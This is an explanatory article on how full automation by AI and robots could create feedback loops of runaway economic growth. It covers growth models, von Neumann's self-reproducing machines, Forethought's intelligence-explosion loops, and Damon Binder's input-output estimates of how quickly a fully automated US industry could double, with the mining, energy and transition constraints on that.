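# AI-driven automation of industry and research: how it could cause runaway growth and concentrate power

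## What is an automation feedback loop, and why has growth not run away before?

An automation feedback loop is a process in which the output of automation (goods, machines, ideas or revenue) is used to produce more automation. Businesses call it a flywheel. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study these loops because AI and robots may one day do most or all of the work of production, including making more AI and robots. Growth could then become far faster than any on record, and the people who owned or governed the automated industry could gain a great deal of power. People still do much of the work in every economy today, so figures for a fully automated economy are calculated rather than measured.

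Suppose, as the simplest case of an automation feedback loop, that robots run a factory and in one year build enough robots, machine tools and floor space to open a second factory like it. The next year the two factories build two more, and after ten years there are 1,024. The robots don't have to improve for this to work, but they do have to do every job involved, from mining the ore to repairing each other. If human electricians must wire each new factory, factories can multiply only as fast as the electricians can wire them. Economists call this kind of constraint a bottleneck. Full automation means that machines can do every task needed for production, including making more machines.

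A whole set of factories could copy itself without any single robot having to do so. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider this the more plausible route. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The title refers to the very fast physical growth that could follow.

### Why growth stays slow while people do the work

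Machines that make machines are nothing new. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study, point out that an industrial economy with people in it can already produce all the kinds of machine it contains. What it cannot manufacture is the people. A standard equation of growth theory shows why this matters so much:

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

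Here Y is yearly output, K is the stock of machines, buildings and other capital, L is the number of workers, and α is the share of income that goes to capital, roughly one third. Doubling both capital and workers doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)), because each worker then has more equipment than they can use well. Doubling output with the same workforce takes eight times as much capital.

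These diminishing returns eventually stop capital from growing. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate s(Y/K) − δ. If s is 25%, δ is 5%, and units are chosen so that one unit of capital per worker yields one unit of output, capital grows by 20% a year at the start. Growth falls to 4.9% when each worker has four units and to 1.25% at eight. It stops at about eleven units, because all the saving goes into replacing worn-out machines.

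More workers would lift that ceiling, but higher output does not produce workers the way it produces machines. The central explanation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023), is that capital accumulates with output but labour does not, so labour becomes the scarcer input and holds output back. Sustained growth has therefore depended on technology that makes each worker more productive. In the developed world, this technology has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, a rate that doubles productivity in about 35 years.

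Growth stayed steady through two centuries of automation because each new machine took over some tasks and left others to people. In the task-based model that Trammell and Korinek review, automating part of the work has the same effect as making workers more productive. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, and output still depends on the number of workers. But steady growth is not guaranteed. World growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Korinek see no reason to insist that it cannot do so again.

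### What changes when machines replace labour

Now let robots do everything that workers did, and let their number rise in step with the rest of the capital stock, so that L becomes cK for some constant c. The equation turns into Y = K^α (cK)^(1−α), which simplifies to

Y = AK, with A = c^(1−α)

Capital no longer has diminishing returns, because doubling it now doubles both the machines and the labour, and so doubles output. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The capital stock grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ is the rate of wear, however large the stock already is. If saving and wear are the same as before and A is 1, growth stays at 20% a year and the economy doubles every three and a half years.

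Those values are only illustrative, and others give much slower growth. If A were 0.4, growth would be 5% a year. If it were 0.2, growth would be zero, because the reinvested output would only replace machines that wear out. Full automation removes the brake on growth, but the speed still depends on how productive the machines are and how much of their output people reinvest.

No machine can yet do all human work, but price also helps explain why nobody has built such robots. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds (1/θ) × α/(1−α), where 1/θ is the cost of a robot that can replace one worker completely. If α is one third, the threshold is half the cost of the robot. Since capital per worker and wages rise as an economy grows, even an expensive robot would eventually be worth building, provided it is possible to build one at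 some finite cost.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, whether the rate is 2% or 200%. The doubling time is constant, and equals 0.69 divided by g for a continuous growth rate g. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. In the robot economy this happens if A increases, for instance because robots become cheaper to make. The table starts both cases from 100 robots. In the superexponential case, which follows an example from Trammell and Korinek, the stock doubles in the first year, triples in the second, and so on.

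| Year | Exponential: robots | Doubling time | Superexponential: robots | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 12 months | 200 | 12 months |
| 2 | 400 | 12 months | 600 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 800 | 12 months | 2,400 | 6.0 months |
| 4 | 1,600 | 12 months | 12,000 | 5.2 months |
| 5 | 3,200 | 12 months | 72,000 | 4.6 months |

Neither kind of growth can continue for ever on a finite planet, but the limits may be a long way off. According to figures Trammell and Korinek cite, sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it.

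### Where the idea came from

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on two parts of the problem separately. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945, first published in German in 1937), he described an economy whose goods come "in the first place from each other", as when steel goes into the machines that make steel. Peskin (2019) explains in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model has no separate producers and consumers, only processes that turn some goods into others, and that it has a balanced state in which the whole economy grows at one constant rate. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

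Von Neumann later asked whether a machine could reproduce at all. A common objection was that it would need a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. He imagined a machine afloat in a "sea" of spare parts, with a memory tape of instructions. The machine picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones until it has built a duplicate with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank, so the tape never has to describe itself, and switches the duplicate on. Von Neumann then gave a formal proof for a more abstract version, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Freitas and Gilbreath note that the spare-parts version leaves out a practical difficulty, because the environment already supplies fairly advanced components.

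In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good applied similar reasoning to design. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good called the likely result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means very fast growth in AI capabilities once AI does the research that improves AI. Good did not show how fast this loop would run, and each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

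NASA's 1980 summer study sketched a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, spend a year setting itself up, and then build 100 tons of its own components every working year from lunar soil. If the number of factories then doubled each working year, there would be 512 after ten working years (twenty calendar years in the team's table), with an output of 51,200 tons a year. The study's better-known figure, about a million tons, comes from a case in which all the factories cooperate on each new copy. Output then multiplies by about 2.7 each working year instead of 2, which compounds into a 24-fold difference.

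The team's central engineering problem was closure, meaning whether the factory could make every part it contains. Earlier studies of space manufacturing, which did not involve replication, had put attainable closure at 90–96% of the material. The rest, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Closing the last few per cent can take far more raw material. For a factory with the material mix of US industry, the team calculated that full closure would require processing almost 3,000 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product, while a design that used only 18 elements would need 45. All the designs passed 90% closure at 14 kilograms of soil or less per kilogram of product. The team called its numbers crude estimates, and they give little indication of how fast replication would be on Earth, but closure remains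 a useful test for any claim that an industry could reproduce itself.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson added machine labour to a growth model. In the model, computers raise the value of human work while they do few jobs, then replace it once they become cheap enough. The supply of machine workers, unlike the human population, can then grow as fast as demand for them. In his numerical example, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Much of this increase depends on his assumption that computer prices keep halving every two years. If prices stay constant, his equation gives growth of little more than 4% even with machine intelligence, because he deliberately assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, which the Y = AK model does not have.

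### Five loops and their delays

Recent writing separates several loops that early authors tended to treat as one. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish loops in AI software, chip technology and chip production. Chip production is a special case of the general loop of robots and factories, while the revenue loop runs through customers and investors. Each loop has a delay between the work and its reward. The delays given below for software and chips are Forethought's 2025 figures, and those for factories are from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

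| Loop | What feeds back | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | AI improves training methods, data and other software, which yield better AI | About 3 months to train a leading model; less for refinements to an existing one |
| Chip technology | AI designs better chips and chip-making equipment, and better AI runs on them | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to make a stock of chips |
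| Chip production | AI and robots build and run more chip factories | Years to build a factory |
| Robots and factories | Robots build more robots, factories and power plants | About 1–3 years for a power plant or high-tech factory, leaving permits aside |
| Revenue | Income from AI pays for more computing power, and so for more and better AI | No standard figure; the time to raise money, obtain chips and install them |

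The delays vary within each loop. A new chip design can often go into production at once, but an advance in the machines that print chips has to wait for a manufacturer to build and install new machines. Delays could also shrink as AI improves the technology behind them. A loop with short delays may still not speed up, because that depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

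The revenue loop differs from the others because it needs no automation of the supply chain and companies can run it today. Investors can shorten it by paying for computing power before the income arrives, and its speed then depends on how long chips and data centres take to arrive. Such spending has room to grow. Information-processing equipment accounted for less than 2% of US output in 2024, according to Trammell and Korinek, who also cite an estimate that the computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. But money only redirects chips, power and labour that somebody has to supply, so without automation further down the chain, this loop eventually meets the same shortages as any other booming industry.

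Forethought expects automation to reach software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can get the training data they need by recording their own staff doing it. Chip research would come next because it is more varied, relies on knowledge that specialists pass from master to apprentice, and requires physical experiments. Chip production would come last because it involves many kinds of physical work across the whole supply chain.

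Davidson and Hadshar extend this reasoning to all of industry in Forethought's study of the industrial explosion. They expect the physical loop to start later than the software loop because physical tasks are more varied, data on them is expensive to gather, and physical work faces real-world frictions that software does not. AI could speed up physical production before then by directing human workers, but Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a one-time gain because people can work only so efficiently.

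They also expect the physical loop to run more slowly once it starts. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can soon run millions of copies, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to manufacture millions. Building a complex factory from scratch also takes longer than training a model. Robot technology may improve more slowly than AI, too. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time for robot technology at perhaps one to four years. That range is a guess and overlaps with the figure for chips, so the case for a slower physical loop rests mainly on the time it takes to make physical things. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

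## How fast could a fully automated industry double itself with today's methods?

In the equation Y = AK, how fast a robot economy grows depends mostly on A, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Governments already record what every industry buys and how much equipment it owns, so researchers can estimate A and calculate how fast a country's industries could reproduce themselves without human workers. For the United States, the estimated doubling time is a little over a year if the economy reinvests everything it makes, and a little over two years if people consume almost half. Both figures assume full automation and no other new technology, and doing without fossil fuels would lengthen them.

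### From purchases to a growth rate

An input-output table is an official record of what every industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the US Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the answers into tables. The work takes so long that the latest full set covers 2017. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, cover ore, electricity and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

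If nobody consumes anything, output has only three uses. Industries use it up in making other goods, as carmakers use up steel, or they replace worn-out equipment with it, or they add it to the equipment they have. So for every good

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

An example with two goods shows how to calculate a growth rate. Suppose an economy makes only metal and machines, and a tenth of its machines wear out each year.

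| For each dollar of yearly output | Metal industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Metal used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines needed as capital | $0.80 | $0.50 |

If the machine industry produces $100 of machines a year, it uses $40 of metal. The metal industry must then produce $50 of metal, because it uses $10 itself. The metal industry needs 0.8 × $50 = $40 of machines and the machine industry needs 0.5 × $100 = $50, for a total of $90. Of the $100 of new machines, $9 replace worn-out ones and $91 add to the stock, which therefore grows at a rate of 91/90, or 1.01 a year. New machines start work at once and help make the next ones, so growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in 0.69 years, or about eight months.

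Now suppose that both industries also need $0.10 of robots for each dollar of output, and that the machine industry makes robots the same way it makes other machines. The capital stock rises to $105. Replacement takes $10.50 of the new machines, and the remaining $89.50 adds to the stock, giving a growth rate of 0.85 per year and a doubling time of 0.81 years. Growth is slower because the economy has to build the robots too.

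Both results are von Neumann growth rates. For hundreds of goods the calculation has the same form, with tables of numbers in place of single ones:

x = Ux + Wx + gCx

Here x is the list of industry outputs, and U, W and C give the inputs used up, the replacements and the capital stock per dollar of output. If every industry depends on the others, only one growth rate g satisfies the equation with positive output in every industry. That rate requires a particular mix of outputs, which in the example is $50 of metal for every $100 of machines.

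QuantEcon's lecture notes *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* give two conditions under which such a maximum exists. Every process must use up something, and the economy must produce every good it uses. Human labour violates the second condition, but robot labour would not. Ore and oil in the ground violate it even with robots, so mining needs separate treatment.

Von Neumann also proved that prices exist at which the growth rate equals the interest rate. In the metal-and-machines economy without robots, metal would have to become 11% more expensive relative to machines, and both industries would then earn 101% a year on their capital. Repricing the metal changes the numbers in the table but leaves the growth rate at 101% a year, because making each product still takes the same physical inputs. Tables in dollars therefore work for calculating growth in physical output, as long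 as each industry makes a fairly uniform product.

### The calculation for the United States

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied the method to 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The table starts with free labour and adds one drag on growth at a time. Emergency use means all plants run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance.

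| Added to the calculation | Growth rate, current plant use | Growth rate, emergency use | Doubling time, emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Saving instead of total reinvestment | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

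If every plant could run every hour of the week, industry would grow at a rate of 0.95 per year after construction lags, doubling in nine months. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between this limit and emergency use. Robots could change tools faster than human crews do, but furnaces and motors would still have to cool down. Longer hours might also wear equipment out faster, which the calculation ignores. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth at emergency use would be about 2.5 percentage points lower, a small change compared with the others.

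The calculation assumes that a robot costs $30,000. Full-size humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Binder compares the robot's parts to those of a car and reasons that mass production would bring the price down to $30,000. If the robot works as fast as a person and almost never stops, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year (8,760 hours at $30 an hour). Its payback time, which is how long it takes to produce as much value as it cost, would then be six weeks.

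Each automated worker also needs computing power. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can perform about 30 times that many. It can also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so one server could replace about 130 people. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. At $70,000 a year per worker, it would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks. Binder gives about one week, but the difference hardly affects the growth rate.

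The payback time can be weeks even though the doubling time is a year, because robots and servers are a small part of what the economy has to build. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction makes up 19.5%, compared with 4.7% of American output today. Machinery rises from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. The payback figures also value a robot's work at human wages, which would change once robots were plentiful.

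Higher costs for automated labour would slow growth more. If robots were ten times as expensive and each worker needed ten times as much computing, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years. At current plant use, the doubling time would be 2.1 years. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than 40%. Carlsmith's range for the brain also spans a factor of 10,000, so the true computing requirement could be well above the tenfold case, and nobody knows whether software could use the hardware as well as a brain does. In a reply to comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed that a thousandfold higher computing cost could slow growth a lot, but expected the effect to be short-lived because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

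### Metals, oil and electricity

Doubling an economy's stock of machines and buildings takes roughly as much metal as the existing stock contains. Miners have already taken the richest ore, so each additional ton of metal needs more digging, crushing and equipment. Binder assumes that halving the ore grade doubles the capital needed per ton.

Copper is the most constraining of the bulk metals. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and people have mined about 800 million tons of copper, nearly all of it still in use. Building a second stock of that size would lower the grade of the last ore mined to 0.37% and raise the capital needed per ton by 40%. Expanding the economy tenfold would lower the grade to about 0.15% and raise the capital per ton to 3.3 times today's level. At around 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming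 separate mineral grains, and Binder cites estimates that extraction then takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy doubling every 1.2 years would grow tenfold in four years, which would bring it close to this limit.

Copper and the other metals still make little difference to the growth rate, because mining them takes a small share of the economy's capital. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much capital, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.78. Iron, which matters most for machinery, is abundant, and even an economy ten times as large would need only about 1.4 times the capital per ton. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring if the wires are thicker. Some minor metals are harder to supply. Dysprosium, used in heat-resistant magnets, occurs mixed with other rare earths, and at large scale miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight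 in unwanted metals. Electronics manufacturers also use gold and silver. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* made a quick estimate that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of them long before that, but Binder's estimates for individual metals do not include gold or silver.

Oil is a larger problem. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder attributes about a third of past consumption to building today's capital stock. On that basis, building a second stock of the same size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel burned along the way. Growing the economy to five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than current methods could extract at any feasible cost. Natural gas would last until the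 economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

Binder wrote that a tenfold economy was impossible under any assumptions about oil resources. A commenter replied that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel commercially, and that making capital goods relies less on oil than on other fuels. Binder conceded that oil has plenty of substitutes and said the claim applied only to today's production methods.

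Switching from fossil fuels to electricity is the cleaner solution. To model this, Binder added new power industries based on published cost data, removed fossil fuels from every other industry, and replaced every three units of fuel energy with one of electricity, because electric motors waste less energy than engines. This raises total electricity demand by 42%. The table shows growth at emergency use, including robot and computing costs but not construction lags. The comparable figure with fossil fuels is 0.79.

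| Sole source of power | Growth rate, 2023 costs | Growth rate, projected 2030 costs | Doubling time, 2023 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.1 years |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 1.9 years |

Only the nuclear case could keep factories running around the clock. A commenter objected that four hours of batteries are far too few for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. In the main calculation, the step called "costlier mining and energy" doubles the capital that all mining needs, including oil and gas wells, and brings growth to 0.70. Binder describes this step as covering both poorer ores and a switch to renewable power, but 0.70 is higher than any of the electrified cases at 2023 costs, so the step is too lenient for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. If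 construction lags reduce growth in the nuclear and battery cases by about a tenth, as they do at similar growth rates elsewhere in the calculation, the doubling time is between 1.6 and 2 years with everything reinvested. Binder's later article similarly puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

### Waiting and consuming

A half-built factory ties up steel and concrete that could be used for production elsewhere. This matters little at ordinary growth rates but a lot in an economy that doubles every year, so the calculation has to include the growth lost while the materials sit idle. If a good takes τ years to enter service, the capital required for it rises by a factor of e^(gτ), where g is the economy's growth rate. A half-year wait for all machines and robots would cut growth in the metal-and-machines economy from 0.85 to 0.60 per year. Slower growth also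 reduces the extra capital required by the wait, so Binder repeats the calculation until the two are consistent.

The main calculation assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders add materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that a new factory takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Two-year projects would mean an average wait of one year, which lowers growth from about 0.66 to 0.59 in Binder's figures, before the extra mining costs are included. Slow construction therefore adds only weeks to a doubling.

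The choice between consuming and reinvesting matters more than anything else in the table. For this step Binder borrows a standard formula for the growth rate that people would choose if they weighed their present consumption against their future consumption:

chosen growth rate = (G − ρ) / η

G is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. The published results correspond to ρ = 0.10 and η = 1.5, which reduce 0.59 to about 0.32. This discount rate is high by the usual standards of economics, but Binder argues that it could be high in practice because existential risk or political instability might cut the future short.

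In this scenario people reinvest more than half of net output, which is what the economy produces after replacing worn-out capital. Americans today consume about four fifths of total output, and most of the rest replaces what wears out. If an automated economy reinvested a fifth of its net output, growth would be roughly 0.2 × 0.59, or 0.12 a year, and doubling would take about six years. The claim that an automated economy would double every year or two therefore depends on people reinvesting much more than they do now, as well as on a change in technology. Binder expects them to do so because returns on capital would be high, and because companies and countries that consumed more would soon fall behind rivals that consumed less.

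One commenter couldn't see where the demand would come from, since people make things today because somebody eventually wants them: "who is buying a car every other day?" In the fastest-growing economy, almost nobody buys cars that often, and factories sell girders, motors and machine tools to other factories. Another commenter compared it to landing on an alien planet and building ever larger automated factories, whose growth doesn't depend on what the local creatures want to buy. That explains how such growth is possible, but the owners would still need a reason to keep reinvesting. The second commenter suggested arms races and attempts to remake the world for an ideology or religion. The first thought these were special cases and not what normally happens in an economy, and the two didn't reach agreement.

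### Two rougher estimates

Davidson and Hadshar's study for Forethought had already arrived at about a year in 2025 by two shorter routes. One compares what factories produce with the capital inside them:

doubling time = value of the capital / value added in a year

A factory's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it bought. For US manufacturing in 2022, the estimate of about two years comes from dividing $5.4 trillion of capital by $2.6 trillion of value added. The page prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake, since other sources give comparable figures in trillions. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. KTI industries, by value added and share of GDP* (2024) puts manufacturing value added in 2022 at $2.89 trillion, which would shorten the estimate slightly, to 1.9 years. CEIC's *United States NIPA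 2023*, a copy of BEA data, shows $2.81 trillion of capital in the makers of nondurable goods alone.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Building factories quickly may cost more, and the calculation leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. They expect day-and-night operation to outweigh both effects. They also suppose that highly capable AI could manage existing equipment well enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

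The other way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do work worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Binder gets six weeks mostly by assuming a lower price, since the yearly value of the work is nearly the same in both estimates.

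Davidson and Hadshar don't think robots could double in five months. The $100,000 covers only a small share of the factory where the robot was made, because the manufacturer spreads the cost of the building over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the number of factories has to double too, and each new robot must cover ten times as much of that cost. Factories would also have to be built in weeks instead of one to two years. These problems shrink if doubling takes about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to a year or less by assuming that AI replaces the engineers and managers whose pay may be half the cost of a robot. They give this method less weight than the comparison of factories with their capital.

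The steps from the raw figures to a one-year doubling time are mostly guesses, and the appendix concludes more cautiously that doubling would take on the "order of a few years, rather than months or decades". It cites the precedent of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled about every two years while in demand, though human workers made them and the rest of the economy supplied the materials.

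The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of factories with their capital, so the two calculations share an origin. They also reach one year for different reasons. Davidson and Hadshar rely on AI making existing equipment more productive, while Binder assumes no such improvement and gets a similar figure by assuming that plants run around the clock and concentrate on making capital goods. The input-output calculation is better because it includes the mines, power stations and builders that supply the factories.

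### Weak points in the method

Input-output analysis assumes that every industry uses inputs in fixed proportions, so making twice as much machinery takes exactly twice as much steel, power and equipment, at any scale. The method has had some success over short periods. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But the United States of 1950 still resembled that of 1945, whereas in the fastest-growing economy the machinery industry's share of output would be sixteen times today's. Assuming fixed proportions probably makes the long-run growth estimate too low, since firms would redesign production once labour was cheap and capital scarce. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster growth could be with such changes.

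The calculation also assumes that the economy already has the right mix of industries. The United States does not have this mix, and Binder estimates that shifting to it would take several years.

BEA reports purchases for 398 industries but capital for only about 70 broader ones, so Binder had to assume that all the detailed industries within a broad one need the same amount of capital per dollar of output. This averaging could hide a small industry with unusually expensive or slow-to-build equipment.

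Semiconductors are the most likely bottleneck. One commenter thought that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the main constraint, if not at the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times, but he admitted that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* explains why spending more might not help quickly. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and engineers have to run real wafers through a factory to find out how defects arise, however good their analysis is.

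Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt are more hopeful in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*. They find that a shortage of skilled people will limit chip manufacturing over the next decade, but they still consider a large expansion plausible. Full automation would remove that shortage but not the wait for printing machines or test results, and the input-output tables have no separate figure for either. Another commenter pointed out that robots might also manage with older chips, which are much easier to make in quantity.

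Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, with no exports, and counts imports as if domestic industries made them with American equipment. This is reasonable for the industrial world as a whole, but less so for a single country that would first have to build the industries it lacks.

The result doesn't depend much on the country. Using coarser tables with 45 industries, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation at current plant use for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable, growth ranges from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with a mean of 0.54, or a doubling every 1.3 years. The American figure is also 0.54, about a tenth lower than the 0.61 from the detailed tables. Binder found no reliable data for China, the largest manufacturer, but expects somewhat faster growth there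 because its industry uses more labour relative to capital.

The largest assumption is full automation, which input-output tables cannot test. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion to be possible but says very little about how likely it is. Economists who forecast a few extra percentage points of growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. Binder accepts that they may be right, but calls this a prediction about technology rather than economics. For the calculation to apply, the technology must do nearly all the work in factories, mines, power stations and building sites, including the repairs, but it need not replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

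## How long would it take to get there from today's economy?

An automated economy could double every year or so only if most of its output were machines, metals and buildings. Rich countries today mostly produce for consumers, so machinery's share of American output would have to rise sixteenfold, or four doublings. This would take time, because hospitals and shopping centres cannot make lathes, and factories need lathes to make more of them. Damon Binder estimates that once machines can do all the work, electricity output, a rough measure of the economy's size, would take four to five years to double and about two more to double again. Before that point, while people still run the factories, the supply of humanoid robots would probably reach millions a year within three years of a surge in demand.

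### A small automated sector inside a large economy

Binder's simplest model begins with investors who set up fully automated mines and factories alongside the ordinary economy. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the von Neumann rate g. It also receives outside goods worth a fraction f of national output Y each year:

dK/dt = gK + fY

If the sector starts from nothing and the ordinary economy stays the same size, the solution is

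K(t) = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as today's whole economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes κ dollars of capital, that happens when K reaches κY, which gives

t = ln(1 + gκ/f) / g

A growth rate of 0.6 is close to the earlier estimate with construction lags and full reinvestment, and κ is about 3 in the United States. Private investment there is about 18% of national output, and about 13% of output goes into physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing. Binder treats 13% as a rough upper limit on f, because automated factories have no use for most of what the rest of the economy makes. With these values, the first doubling takes 4.5 years, or 12.5 years if investors divert only 0.1% of output.

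Cutting the outside funding by a factor of 130 causes a delay of only eight years because the sector soon outgrows that funding. After 0.69/g years, or 14 months, the sector's own production adds more to its capital than outsiders do, whatever the value of f. The growth rate g matters more. If it were 0.3, the first doubling would take 6.9 years with the larger investment and almost 23 with the smaller one.

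Setting κ at 3 is somewhat pessimistic. A sector that grows 60% a year by reinvesting its net output must produce at least 60 cents a year from each dollar of capital, so its own κ is at most 1.7. Using 1.7 shortens the first doubling from 4.5 years to 3.6. But an f of 13% is optimistic, because it would leave the ordinary economy almost nothing to replace worn-out buildings and machines, so that economy would shrink.

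### Changing 71 industries at once

The simple model also leaves out the mix of goods, so Binder modelled the transition with a 71-industry version of the American input-output tables. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry produces and where new equipment goes. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and new equipment has to come from what is left after other industries buy their inputs, worn-out capital is replaced and households consume. Binder keeps consumption at today's level so that living standards do not fall.

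What the planner eventually wants to produce makes little difference. According to the turnpike theorem, a result from 1950s growth theory, the best route to almost any distant goal is to move first to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there, and turn towards the goal near the end, much as a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach a motorway.

In the model, machinery and primary metals double within months because they start small. Of the industries that growth depends on, electricity and other utilities are the slowest to double, because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Since every industry uses energy, Binder considers utilities the best single measure of the economy's size. At emergency use, with plants running day and night, utilities double after 2.4 years, quadruple after 3.8 and reach eight times their starting level after 4.9.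 The third doubling takes 1.1 years, close to the fastest rate the economy can sustain. At current plant use, utilities reach the same levels after 4.3, 6.2 and 7.7 years.

Those figures assume that new equipment starts work immediately and that people save as much as the planner likes. The table relaxes both assumptions but keeps emergency use. The wait is the average time between investing in a piece of capital and putting it to work.

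| Most that people save | Years to double, no wait | Years to double, half-year wait | Years to double, one-year wait | Years to quadruple, half-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 50% of output | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 8.5 |

Binder considers average waits of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic, which gives the estimate of four to five years. Saving more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Saving too little causes delay. Binder describes the 30% row as roughly today's saving rate, but American private investment is only 18% of output. When Binder limits saving to 20%, the first doubling takes close to six years even with no waits. The estimate of four to five years therefore assumes a large shift from consuming to investing.

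Converting existing buildings and machines would not help much. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, many of them in housing, shops and health care. Binder found that letting the planner demolish or convert them would save a few months at most, even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of their value. Most of these assets are in use, and houses contain little that a factory needs.

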